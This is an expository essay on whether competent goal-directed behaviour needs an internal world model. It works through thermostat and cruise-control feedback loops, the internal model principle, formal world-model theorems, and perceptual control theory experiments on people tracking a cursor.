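# Can competent goal-directed behaviour arise without an internal world model?

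## Feedback loops, goals and what counts as a world model

A world model is, loosely, something inside a system that represents the system's surroundings and helps determine what the system does next. Engineers, biologists, psychologists and AI researchers all use the idea, but they disagree about how much of a world model a system needs to reach a goal. A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature despite sunshine and open windows. A bacterium, which has no nervous system, moves towards food, and a fielder gets to where a ball will land without solving any equations of flight. All three do this reliably, but people still dispute whether anything inside them represents the room, the food or the path of the ball.

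Some of the disagreement is about what competence requires. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that an agent usually cannot observe the true state of its surroundings, so to behave competently it needs an internal belief about the possible states and a way to update that belief from observations. The paper traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 treated intelligence as the building of an internal stand-in for reality that an agent can use to predict events before it acts. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action alone. Some students of control theory add that a thermostat contains no model of the room, not even an "implicit" one.

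The rest of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is still ambiguous, because people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and predictors of a system's dynamics, and one can even view a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) doubt that "internal model" refers to a single formal concept across the disciplines that use it.

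Brain scientists are also unsure when to use the word "representation". In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short accounts of brain activity in people looking at faces, and asked how far they agreed with six descriptions of that activity. The respondents preferred to say that the brain "responds to" or "processes" the face. *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (Favela and Machery, 2024) reports that they were on average uncertain about "represents" and similar words. If specialists are unsure how to describe a brain area that responds to faces, inspecting a thermostat is unlikely to settle what counts as a world model. It helps to have a device simple enough to describe completely.

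### The proportional loop

A proportional controller is such a device. The quantity it keeps near a chosen value is the *controlled variable*, here the temperature of a room, and the chosen value is the *reference*, r. A sensor supplies the *perception*, p, a signal that reports the controlled variable; the word implies nothing about consciousness. The *error* is r − p. The controller multiplies the error by a fixed number c, its gain, and the result is its output o, here the power of a heater:

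o = c(r − p)

The room obeys a second equation. Assume a perfect sensor, so that p is also the actual temperature:

dp/dt = k·o + d

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes. The constant k is how fast a unit of heating warms the room, and d is the *disturbance*, the combined effect of everything except the heater, such as sun, draughts or a crowd of guests. Together the two equations form a *negative feedback* loop, because the error drives an output that reduces the error.

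To see what the loop achieves, put the controller's equation into the room's and write e for the error. With a constant reference,

de/dt = −kc·e − d

If there is no disturbance, the solution is e(t) = e(0)·exp(−kct). The error decays at rate kc. With a constant disturbance the error stops changing when kc·e = −d, and the full solution is

e(t) = −d/(kc) + [e(0) + d/(kc)]·exp(−kct)

The starting error still dies away at rate kc, but an error of size d/(kc) remains for as long as the disturbance lasts.

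Suppose the controller adds 2 kilowatts for each degree of error, and each kilowatt warms the room by 0.05 degrees a minute. Then kc is 0.1 per minute. With no disturbance, a room that starts 5 degrees too cold is 1.8 degrees too cold after ten minutes and a quarter of a degree too cold after thirty. If an open window cools the room by 0.05 degrees a minute, the temperature settles half a degree below the reference. Doubling c halves both that gap and the time the room takes to settle, but a real room responds late, so too large a gain makes the temperature overshoot and swing. *Integral control*, in which the output also depends on the error accumulated over time, removes the remaining gap.

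However the disturbance varies, if it never exceeds some size D, the error ends up no larger than D/(kc). A moving reference causes a similarly small error. If someone turns the dial up steadily at m degrees a minute, the room follows with a lag of m/(kc) degrees.

The controller's equation contains only a gain, a reference and an incoming signal. Neither d nor k appears in it, and the controller has no sensor for the window, no estimate of the draught and no record of either. Yet once the room has settled, the heater's output equals −d/k, exactly the heating that cancels the draught. The window cools the room by 0.05 degrees a minute, and the heater, running at 1 kilowatt, warms it at the same rate. The two intuitions about models conflict here, because the output matches a disturbance that no part of the controller detects. One can take this either as proof that control needs no model or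 as a sign that the loop contains a hidden model.

### Competence, and how many goals

*Goal-directed competence* means reaching or holding an outcome across a range of disturbances and starting points. The definition leaves out what is inside the system, because including it would settle in advance whether competence requires a world model. Anyone who claims that a system is competent must name the outcome and the range. For the proportional loop, the outcome might be a temperature within half a degree of the reference. The range is then every disturbance no larger than kc times half a degree, from any starting temperature the heater can correct.

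Competence in this sense comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and returns there after a shove, but a low wall across the slope stops it. A robot with instructions to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the wall. Both systems produce the same outcome, but the robot does so despite far more kinds of interference.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines good regulation more formally. The definition starts with a "good set" of states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent regulates well if some set of joint states of agent and environment lies inside the good set and the pair never leaves that smaller set once in it. This is weaker than the definition above, because regulation need only succeed from one starting state. Virgo and colleagues also stress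 that the good set comes from an observer. In the room example, a designer or a biologist chooses the range of 19 to 25 °C, since the physics of the room does not single it out.

Some systems have one fixed goal, while others accept many goals on demand. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies the second kind. Its agent is a *policy*, a rule that takes a goal and what the agent has observed so far, and returns an action. A goal can combine simpler goals, either in sequence or as alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which requires every step in a fixed series to succeed, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to fail and how hard engineers are to find.

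A thermostat's dial also sets different goals, but they are all temperatures, and the manufacturer can build in one rule that serves them all, which is to add heat when the room is too cold. When goals vary freely, an action that helps with one can ruin another, so a policy that does well on all of them has to tell these cases apart. An argument that the thermostat needs no model, or that the robot needs one, therefore carries over poorly to the other device.

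### Five meanings of "model"

The weakest meaning is *shared information*. In this sense, a device has a model of its surroundings if knowing its state improves your guess about them at all. Information theory measures this as mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is your uncertainty about the surroundings Y minus the uncertainty that remains once you know the device's state X. Nearly everything meets this standard. You can guess from a stone's warmth that it has lain in the sun, and anyone who knows k can work out the draught from the heater's settled output.

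A *structural model* has parts whose relations to each other match relations between things outside it. In an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, the gear ratios match the ratios of the planets' periods. Testing for a structural model means opening the device, identifying which part stands for which outside thing, and checking that the relations correspond. A single part cannot pass this test by itself because the test compares relations between parts. Engineers who speak of model-based control usually mean a structural model, in which signals in the controller affect one another as the corresponding physical quantities do.

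In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They used "model" to mean a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's. As Virgo and colleagues explain the idea, the regulator behaves like a coarse-grained version of the system. A mapping exists if each state of the system goes with exactly one state of the regulator. A stricter version also requires that when the system moves to its next state, the regulator moves to the matching one.

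In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, a world model is usually a predictive model. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation, within a bounded error, of the probability that a given action will take the environment from one state to another. They exclude representations of the present state alone, which do not predict the results of actions. Their test calculates these probabilities without inspecting the agent's internals, by giving the agent many goals and recording which action its policy selects for each. They prove that this method works for any agent competent at enough multi-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

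An *attributed model* depends on an observer as well as on the device. Virgo and colleagues assign to each internal state of the device a set of states that the environment might be in, and treat that set as the device's belief. The assignment must be consistent, meaning that when the device moves to a new internal state, its new belief includes every environment state that remains possible given its old belief, the action taken and the sensor reading received. A device has an attributed model if an observer can write down such an assignment. The beliefs can be false, because the environment in the assignment may differ from the real one. The assignment can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its one belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues concede that a doorstop has a model under their theorem, but doubt that anyone should take that model seriously.

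### A thermometer under the five tests

A thermometer is a good test case because it controls nothing. It shares information with the room, but it has no structural model, since the height of its one column stands in no relation to any other part. Calling the height a one-variable model of the temperature only restates that the two share information. Placing one thermometer indoors and another outdoors, and adding a part that subtracts one reading from the other, creates a small structural model, because the difference corresponds to the direction of heat flow through the wall.

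Whether a thermometer passes the mapping test depends on its quality. In an ideal thermometer, each temperature corresponds to one height, so the mapping exists. A real thermometer lags. At 20 °C it stands a little low while the room is warming and a little high while it is cooling, so it fails the test because the temperature no longer determines the height, even though the height still carries a lot of information about the temperature. The doorstop passes, because every state of the house maps to the doorstop's one state, but it shares no information with the house.

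No one could recover a predictive model from a thermometer's policy, because a thermometer takes no actions and accepts no goals. This is why Richens and colleagues assume that an agent has at least two available actions, since with fewer it would make no choices from which a model could be recovered.

Attributing beliefs to a thermometer is easy by comparison. An observer can assign to each height of the column the belief that the room is at about that temperature, with a wider margin if the instrument lags, and the beliefs change sensibly with each reading. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He then imagined cutting the wires to the furnace, which in effect leaves a thermometer. He still wanted to say that the device knows whether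 the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it. He thought such ascriptions were justified when they help people understand, predict or repair a machine, and he preferred to ascribe no more than those purposes require. On that basis stones have no beliefs, and presumably doorstops have none either, so he is stricter here than the theorem of Virgo and colleagues.

The thermometer thus passes on shared information and attribution and fails on structure and prediction, while its result on the mapping depends on how fast it responds. Passing these tests does nothing to regulate the room. A working thermostat also has a rule that connects the reading to the heater, and anyone who says that the thermostat succeeds *because* it has a model needs to explain how that rule amounts to one. The attributed model offers the start of an explanation, since Virgo and colleagues also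 require that a regulator's actions keep its ascribed goal satisfied according to its ascribed beliefs. This requirement can't apply to a thermometer, which takes no actions.

### The designer's model and the device's

Whoever chose the gain in the proportional loop had to know that the heater warms the room rather than cools it, because the error grows exponentially if kc is negative. To hold the temperature to within half a degree, they also needed a rough idea of k and of the worst likely draught. This knowledge is a model by any of the stricter meanings, but it is in the engineer's head or notes, and the controller would work the same if both the memory and the notes were lost.

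One objection is that the gain embodies the engineer's knowledge, so the device contains the model implicitly. This has some merit. Most values of c would control the room badly or not at all, and the engineer's understanding explains why this device has a good one. Someone who knew the engineer's intended tolerance could use c to make a guess about the room, but that person would be supplying most of the model. A second controller that got the same gain from a lucky guess would heat the room in the same way, and a complete explanation of how it does so would include c, r and p but not the engineer. How a device came to have its parts is a separate question from how the parts work, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

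The same holds where there was no designer. Natural selection tuned the bacterium over a long history of success and failure, but that history is not part of the cell. The same is true of trained networks, though the term *model-free training* can mislead. It means training a policy by reward without giving it a predictive model or training one separately. The term describes how the network was trained and leaves open what it learned. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that agents trained this way may learn implicit world models.

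## The thermostat and the cruise control

In 2009 Richard Kennaway, who had programmed a simulated walking robot using simple feedback loops, argued that control needs no model, implicit or otherwise. He thought almost everyone new to the subject intuitively assumes that, to hold a variable steady, a controller must contain a model of the process, measure or predict whatever disturbs it, and calculate an action that will have the right effect. Kennaway accepted that engineers can build controllers that do all this, but denied that the task requires it.

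One of Kennaway's main examples was a car's cruise control, which senses the car's speed but not the gradient, the headwind or the added weight of passengers. He pictured the controller sealed in a cell with a needle, a mark and a knob, where it only turns the knob in proportion to the distance between the needle and the mark. On a steep enough descent, the car will exceed its set speed even with the throttle fully closed, and the controller will keep applying the same rule, with no prediction of the rule's success to compare with the failure.

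He also set his readers a puzzle about a thermostat that turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C. Someone puts a candle beside it, which keeps the thermostat 5 °C warmer than the room. The thermostat still cycles between 20 and 21 °C, but the room drops to between 15 and 16 °C. A device with separate estimates of its own temperature and the room's could in principle detect the candle, but the thermostat has only one reading for both.

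Kennaway used "model" to mean a structural model, and he found none in the proportional rule, o = c(r − p). The gain c, the reference r, the perception p and the output o are not models. The equation that connects them is a model, but it belongs to the engineer and describes the controller rather than the road. The rule acts on the world without mapping to anything in it. In his view, one might as well call a hammer a model of a nail, and people who say that the controller's model is "implicit" are really saying that it is absent.

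### The replies

One reader proposed shared information as the test of whether a system has a model, and a thermostat passes that test. Kennaway answered that this changed the meaning of the word "model". He was willing to call the bend of a thermostat's metal strip a trivial one-variable model of the temperature, but a thermometer has that model too and controls nothing. The thermostat works because of its switching rule, which is not a model of anything. I also think shared information is the wrong test for what control requires, since the reader agreed that the thermostat needs no information about the sun.

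Other readers argued that the designer has the model. One said that tuning is part of installing such a controller, so every control system includes a model, which for simple processes is in the engineer's head and is used only once. Another compared the thermostat to a sensible person who repeats what worked before in a familiar situation. This reader said the person still acts rationally, because the action is a cached result of earlier reasoning, just as the thermostat's rule is a cached result of the engineer's.

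Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model but said that the finished device does not use it, and noted that inventors are sometimes wrong about how their own inventions work. His critic replied that the designer's earlier reasoning still explains why, of all the controllers that could have been built, the ones we come across tend to be good. Kennaway did not dispute that. Another participant pointed out that the two no longer disagreed about what happens when a person designs a thermostat and switches it on.

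The comparison with a sensible person is limited, because a person whose habit stops working can think the problem through again. The thermostat beside the candle follows a rule that its engineer worked out, and it has no way to redo that reasoning when the rule fails.

Another reader defined "implicit" more precisely. For some control problems, a simple linear rule does exactly as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and the rule's implicit assumptions are those the reasoner would need to act the same way. For the proportional rule, the assumption is roughly that disturbances will average out to zero, which isn't true on a long hill.

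### A hill and a stored number

The controlled variable is the car's speed, with a reference of 30 metres per second (108 km/h). We set k = 1 and c = 0.5 per second, and ignore air resistance. The car then meets a hill with a slope of about one in ten, which takes 1 m/s off its speed every second, so d = −1 m/s².

The speed stops falling when the controller's push equals the pull of the hill, which happens when 0.5 × (30 − p) = 1. The car therefore settles at 28 m/s, almost exactly reaching that speed after ten seconds and staying there for as long as the hill lasts. The proportional rule produces a push only when there is an error, so it cannot hold the car at 30 m/s on a hill.

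Kennaway mentioned that cruise controls typically use either this rule or *PID control*, which adds an integral and a derivative term. The integral term matters to his argument because it gives the controller a memory:

o = c(r − p) + z

dz/dt = b(r − p)

The stored number z, the integrator, rises while the car is too slow and falls while it is too fast. Since z stays constant only when the error is zero, the loop can settle only there. On the hill, it settles with the car at 30 m/s and z at +1, equal and opposite to the disturbance. With b = 0.0625 per second squared, the error t seconds after the hill begins is t·exp(−t/4). The speed drops to about 28.5 m/s after four seconds and is back within 0.14 m/s of the reference after twenty.

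Anyone who knows the car can infer the hill from z, but they could also infer other things. An accumulated error in speed is a distance, and z = +1 means that the car is 16 metres behind where it would have been at a constant 30 m/s. A headwind that slowed the car as much as the hill does would also bring z to +1. If the engine were half as effective, so that k = 0.5, the same hill would bring z to +2. The settled value is −d/k, and the controller cannot separate d from k or divide d into gradient and wind. As a model of the hill, z also fails the structural test because, like the thermometer's column, it is a single signal.

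Still, z is a stored number that can be out of date, which makes it at least a candidate for a model. The proportional controller has nothing like it. When the road levels off, z is still at +1, so the engine keeps pushing as if the car were still climbing, and the speed rises to about 31.5 m/s before z runs down. The proportional controller would have brought the car from 28 back to 30 m/s with no overshoot. You would expect the same overshoot from a driver who hadn't noticed the top of the hill.

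### The internal model principle

The *internal model principle*, a theorem Francis and Wonham published in 1976 for linear systems, explains why the integrator has to be there. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reviews its development since then. The setting has three parts: the *plant*, which is the thing under control (here the car); the controller; and an *exosystem*, a process that generates the disturbances and any changes in the reference. The exosystem produces a different disturbance for each starting state, so it defines a class of disturbances.

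The principle applies to controllers that bring the error to exactly zero for every disturbance in the class, even if the plant's parameters change somewhat. Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller must use feedback of the regulated variable, and that its feedback loop must contain a "suitably reduplicated model" of how the outside signals evolve, meaning a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

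The reason is easiest to see when the error is the controller's only input. Once regulation is perfect, that input stays at zero, but the engine still has to push against the hill. The controller must therefore generate the right output from zero input. For a constant disturbance, it needs an integrator, a part that holds its value when its input is zero. If the disturbance is a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator that keeps swinging at the same frequency without input.

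Suppose the car reaches rolling hills, where the disturbance is a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 m/s² and a frequency of 0.5 radians per second. One cycle takes 12.6 seconds, so at 30 m/s the crests are about 377 metres apart. With proportional control alone, the speed swings by about 1.4 m/s either side of 30 m/s. Adding the integrator increases the swing to 1.6 m/s, because the integrator responds so late that on balance it pushes with the slope instead of against it.

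Now replace the integrator with two stored numbers, x and y:

o = c(r − p) + x

dx/dt = g(r − p) − 0.5y

dy/dt = 0.5x

When the error is zero, x and y drive each other in an oscillation of constant size at 0.5 radians per second. Any error changes the size and timing of the oscillation until it cancels the effect of the road. With g = 0.25 per second squared, the remaining error falls below 0.01 m/s within a minute. The same device does not help on a steady hill.

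| Controller | Error left on the steady hill | Swing left on the rolling road |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Proportional and integrator | none | 1.6 m/s |
| Proportional and oscillator | 2 m/s | none |

A controller that had to cope perfectly with both roads would need both an integrator and an oscillator.

The condition about changing parameters is also essential. An engineer who knew the road could record the right throttle movements in advance and play them back in time with the hills, with no feedback and no oscillator fed by the error. This would work perfectly until the engine lost a tenth of its power, after which a tenth of each slope's effect would remain. The feedback oscillator would still remove the whole swing, and in this example it does so for any positive k. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) gives the intuition.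 If the altered plant is still linear and the loop is still stable, everything in the loop ends up moving at the exosystem's frequencies, which the internal model can still generate.

In his 2018 note *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham restates the result using only sets and functions. He borrows an illustration from Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head and not the one before his eyes. The river wanders, but Wonham says any typical path will serve as the shape, because a small perturbation moves the outside world onto a neighbouring path of the same dynamics. In the driving example, the controller can work out from the error how high the hills are and when they begin, but their frequency has to be built in.

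Wonham's example involves a world whose dynamics stay the same and a simple, linear plant. As Bin and colleagues explain, the controller must reproduce the input that the plant needs to stay at zero error, and in a nonlinear plant this input can differ in form from the disturbance. If the engine's push were not proportional to the throttle setting, a pure sine wave in the road could also require throttle movements at two or three times its frequency, and the controller would need parts that generate those movements. The controller copies the pattern of its own successful output, which has the same form as the road when the car is linear.

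If engineers can accept a small error, feedback without an internal model can achieve it, but only with a high gain. To reduce the swing on the rolling road to 0.1 m/s, the proportional controller would need a gain c of about 10 per second, twenty times the original value. An error of 1 m/s would then require an acceleration of 10 m/s², more than almost any car can manage. Adding the internal model eliminates the error at a moderate gain but makes the controller more complicated.

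### What the theorem assumes

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* rebuilds Wonham's abstract version of the theorem from four assumptions, and the familiar conclusion depends on all of them. The first is that the world divides into environment, plant and controller, and that nothing influences the environment. The second is that the controller succeeds, meaning that from any starting point the whole system eventually enters the target states and stays there. The third is that once the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. The fourth is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system.

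The paper's definition of a model is close to the stricter version of the mapping test, in which the match between states has to hold at each step. The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the on-target behaviour of the *whole* system, including the car and the controller itself. Only the fourth, which the paper describes as hard to motivate, makes this a model of the environment. That assumption can fail without affecting the driving. If the integrator is split into two whose outputs add up, they might settle on the hill at 0.5 and 0.5, or at 0.2 and 0.8, depending on where they started, so the hill no longer determines the controller's state.

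The third assumption rules out many more real controllers. If gusts of wind keep changing the car's speed, and the target is to stay within half a metre per second of 30, the controller has to keep reacting to its sensor even while the car is on target. So does a proportional loop whose target is a band of temperatures. Even without noise, the error on the hill shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, a critique that asks whether the theorem can reveal anything about agents in general, suggests treating very small errors as zero, but questions whether this would be safe in every system, because small differences can grow.

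When the assumptions do hold, the Bayesian reading takes the controller's belief to be the set of world states compatible with its present state, as in other attributed models. When z is +1 and the car is on target, the belief is that the disturbance is −1 and the speed is 30. These beliefs change over time just as a Bayesian reasoner's should, if the reasoner considers only which states are possible and not how probable they are.

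However, the controller is an odd kind of Bayesian reasoner. When it is on target, its observations carry no information that could affect its next belief. Its beliefs also never overlap, so it cannot start with a vague idea of the hill and narrow it down. All the learning happened earlier, while there was still an error, and the theorem does not cover that period. I think this is the most useful point the Bayesian reading brings out, because a driver would be most interested in those first twenty seconds of coping with a hill.

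Like other attributed beliefs, these need not be about anything real. Wonham once called the environment a "convenient fiction" that lets a designer specify which disturbances the controller must handle. The Bayesian version also allows the environment to be fictional.

### How much this takes from Kennaway

More basically, critics of the principle object that a match between two systems can be a coincidence. *Seven Ways* gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Their hands always agree, so each is a model of the other in the theorem's sense, but smashing one doesn't affect the other. The paper also retells an example from Imran Thobani about a radioactive rock on a beach. The first wave of the day is either a high one that throws the rock up the beach for good or a low one that drags it to the seabed. After that, high and low waves alternate every hour. The rock's decay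 shows how many hours have passed and its position shows how the sequence began, so you could work out every later wave from the two together. The rock meets the theorem's conditions even though it doesn't control anything.

These examples count against reading the theorem as a test for world models, but I don't think they rule out counting the integrator as one. When the hill changes, an error appears and moves z to a new value. This causal connection lets the car return to 30. Removing z would bring back the 2 m/s error, whereas removing the rock would not affect the waves.

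So the principle does contradict Kennaway on one point. He held that control does not inherently require a model, but one version of the task, exact cancellation that survives changes in the plant, requires something that deserves to be called one. The oscillator even meets his own definition of a model, because its two signals drive each other in the same way as the disturbance and its quarter-cycle-shifted partner do outside. The integrator is the simplest member of the same family. Its one signal stays constant because the hill does, and whether to call it a model is largely a matter of taste.

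The theorem does not refute his original examples, because neither meets its standard. A proportional cruise control leaves an error on every hill, and an on-off thermostat never stops cycling. A designer who will accept a small error can do without the copy.

The copy also contains much less than people usually mean by a world model. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer on the abstract theorem, explains that one of the theorem's conditions merges any two states of the environment that never lead to different behaviour by the controller. A hill and a headwind that slow the car equally therefore count as a single state. The controller has no record of the weather or where the road goes, and it cannot predict what would happen if the driver took a different route. Wonham himself wrote that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence".

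A change of speed shows how little information about the road the controller contains. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the plant and controller to an attentive but passive audience, but the rhythm of the hills depends on how fast the car is going. If the driver raises the setting to 36 m/s, the same hills arrive at 0.6 radians per second. The oscillator is still tuned to 0.5, so the car's speed again swings by about 1.1 m/s. The controller has nothing that corresponds to the 377 metres between crests, the one fact about the road that would have carried over to the new speed.

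## People steadying a cursor: perceptual control theory

William Powers, a control engineer who moved into psychology, thought that people and animals work much like cruise control. His book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) set out *perceptual control theory*, which holds that an organism varies its actions as needed to keep its perceptions at reference values. For example, a driver following another car presses the pedal harder on some stretches than on others to keep the distance they see about the same. A small community still works on the theory, and its international association lists a 36th conference for 2026.

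A driver sets a cruise control's reference, but Powers argued that an organism sets its own through a hierarchy of loops, in which higher loops act by setting the references of lower ones. *Behavior*, a 2015 summary of his book of the same title, gives the example of bending a wrist. A higher loop sets a new reference for the wrist, and the wrist's loop adjusts the references of many muscle loops, without any loop calculating a command for each muscle. Powers proposed about nine levels, running from muscle tension through posture and sequences of movement to abstract principles. He explained learning as reorganisation of the loops, in which lasting error causes random changes until the error falls.

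The theory allows for internal models. Powers suggested that references are recordings of past perceptions. A higher loop retrieves a recording and sends it to a lower loop, which acts until the present perception matches it. In imagination, the recording returns to the higher loop instead, so that loop receives the perception it specified while the muscles stay still. This allows someone to try out a plan in their head, but because the specified perception always arrives, imagination alone can't show that the real action would fail. Predicting failure would require some record of how the world responds. The 2015 summary describes a satellite with such a record: one loop estimates the satellite's inertia from its response to the thrusters, and another uses the estimate to set how hard they fire. Powers thought a great deal of behaviour needs no estimate of this kind, and he and his colleagues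 tested the idea on a task simple enough to model completely.

### Holding a cursor on a mark

In the task, a person moves a mouse or handle to keep a cursor on a stationary mark. A computer adds a slowly varying disturbance to the hand's effect on the cursor's position. Only the cursor and the mark appear on the screen. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, reports a one-minute trial in which a practised person kept the cursor an average (root-mean-square) distance of 10.6 pixels from the mark, about 1% of the range over which it could have moved.

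If the cursor's position were a stimulus that determined the hand's position, the two should be strongly correlated. In Marken's trial, the cursor's position explained only 5% of the variance in the hand's position, or 12% if he allowed for a delay of 600 milliseconds. His online demonstration, *Nature of Control* (Marken, 2014), gives typical results for people who have learned the task. The correlation between cursor and hand is usually between −0.2 and 0.2, while the correlation between the hand and the disturbance, which the person can't see, is stronger than −0.99.

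### Causation without correlation

The odd numbers follow from the equations of the loop. Let o be the hand's position, p the cursor's and d the disturbance, and put the reference at zero. Suppose the person acts as an integrating controller, moving the hand at a speed proportional to the error:

do/dt = −b·p

p = o + d

The cursor's position is then proportional to the hand's *speed*. Measuring the hand's position from its average, its correlation with its own speed over a run of length T depends on

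∫ o·(do/dt) dt = ½[o(T)² − o(0)²]

The right side can't grow without limit, because the hand stays on the desk. The correlation is the right side divided by a quantity that keeps growing with the length of the run, so it shrinks towards zero. The hand passes through any given place about as often going left as going right, so its position doesn't help predict its velocity. The second equation explains the mirror image. Since o = p − d and good control keeps p small, o is almost exactly −d.

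Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated this loop for 1,000 seconds, with a gain b of 100 per second and a disturbance that varied over about a second. His correlations resemble those of practised people:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | People, in *Nature of Control* | Simulation by Kennaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and perception | Yes, both ways | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.002 |
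| Disturbance and perception | Yes | close to 0 | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No, only through the perception | stronger than −0.99 | −0.999 |

In a simulation of that length, any correlation below about 0.05 could be due to chance. The strong correlation is therefore between the only two variables with no direct link. Many statistical methods for inferring causes assume *faithfulness*, roughly that there is no causation without correlation. Defenders of this assumption usually argue that two influences would cancel exactly only by a very unlikely coincidence. Kennaway replies that a control loop routinely cancels disturbances, and that changing its parameters or collecting more data does not restore the missing correlations.

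Measuring most of the disturbance hardly helps either. The output plus the whole disturbance would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the perception. When he treated a tenth of the disturbance's variance as unmeasured, the output plus the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with the perception.

The near-zero correlation between output and perception depends on the integration. In the proportional loop that heated the room, o = c(r − p), so when the reference is constant, output and perception correlate at exactly −1. Even in the integrating loop, comparing the cursor's position with the hand's speed makes the causal link easy to see. Marken's 5% is therefore evidence against a rule that ties the hand's position to the cursor's position, but is only weak evidence against rules in general. Kennaway adds that samples taken close enough together can reveal links of this kind, but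 samples taken too far apart lose them entirely.

In another of Marken's demonstrations, *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* (2014), the computer plays the same disturbance twice within a minute. The hand movements in the two halves typically have a correlation of about 0.99, but the cursor movements have one close to zero. Marken's explanation is that the cursor affects the hand, but the hand's simultaneous effect on the cursor masks the link. Masking can't fully explain the result, because a noiseless loop would produce the same cursor movements both times, once any difference in its starting state had died away. The small errors on the screen must come largely from noise, such as tremor, which differs between the halves, while the hand's large movements follow the disturbance that both halves share. The person is certainly using the cursor, because people who shut their eyes for the second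 half and try to repeat their movements from memory can't keep the cursor on the mark.

Like the stored number z in the cruise control on the hill, the hand carries nearly complete information about the disturbance d, yet no step in the equations estimates d.

### Which mechanism predicts the hand?

Correlations that fit a control loop might fit other mechanisms too. Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, had one person use a handle to keep a cursor level with a moving target. The target first went up and down at a steady speed, taking 2.8 seconds each way. They fitted three models to the result:

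- A stimulus-response model made the handle's position proportional to the target's.
- A planning model reproduced the target's movement from what it had learned in practice.
- A control model moved the handle by 8.64 units per second for each unit of error between cursor and target.

The simulated handle correlated with the real one at 0.977 for the stimulus-response and planning models and 0.989 for the control model, so all three models were defensible at this stage.

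Bourbon and Powers then changed the conditions without refitting the models or letting the person practise. When the target's speed varied at random, the stimulus-response model still did well (0.989), because the right handle position was still proportional to the target's. A plan learned from the steady movement would have mistimed the handle movements. Finally, they added an unseen disturbance to the cursor. If the handle only copies the target, the full disturbance remains in the cursor's position, whereas the control model moves the handle to oppose it. In a later note on the experiment, Powers wrote that the person's behaviour matched the control model's predictions with good accuracy.

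This is good evidence that people use feedback, but the competing models were weak. The planning model did not use the cursor's position, and few people would defend such a theory of tracking. The experiment did not include a model that combines feedback with predictions, so it can't show that people make no predictions.

An earlier experiment by Marken and Powers bears more directly on what a person stores. Partway through a run, they reversed the handle's effect on the cursor, without a jolt that would have revealed the change. For about 0.4 seconds, both the person and the control model pushed the cursor away from the target faster and faster, as any control loop with the wrong sign must. Then the person regained control and the model did not. Marken and Powers repaired the model by adding a second loop that detects when the cursor is running away and reverses the sign of the first loop.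 The thermostat's engineer had to know that heaters warm rooms. The repaired model has to store a comparable fact, which way the handle moves the cursor, and correct it when it becomes false. This is only one fact, but it is about how the world responds to action, which is what a predictive model represents.

The simpler model can match people closely as long as the handle works normally. *Pursuit Tracking and Analysis* (Powers, 2006) gives two example runs in which the simulated hand differed from the real one by 3.4% and 3.1% of its range. The person's own tracking errors were 7.4% and 7.3%, so the model was reproducing some of the person's mistakes. Powers had fitted the model's four adjustable numbers, including a delay of roughly an eighth of a second, to those same runs. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues,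 2017) reports a stricter comparison in 20 people, which found that a model fitted to one person's tracking simulates that person better than a model fitted to someone else's.

### The behavioural illusion

A psychologist who varies a stimulus and records a response normally hopes to learn something about the person. Powers warned that when the person is controlling something, the relation between stimulus and response may mostly reflect the environment. He called this the *behavioural illusion*.

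Let a be the sensitivity of the mouse, meaning how far the cursor moves for each unit of hand movement, so that p = a·o + d. If the person acts as a proportional controller, o = c(r − p), then the hand settles at

o = c(r − d)/(1 + ac)

With a = 1 and c = 50, each extra unit of disturbance moves the hand by −0.98 units. A person who reacts twice as strongly, with c = 100, moves it by −0.99 units, a difference few experiments could detect. If c is 50 but the mouse is half as sensitive (a = 0.5), the hand moves by −1.92 units, and an experimenter who ignored the cursor might report that the person had become twice as responsive to the disturbance. When ac is large, the slope is close to −1/a, which depends only on the sensitivity of the mouse.

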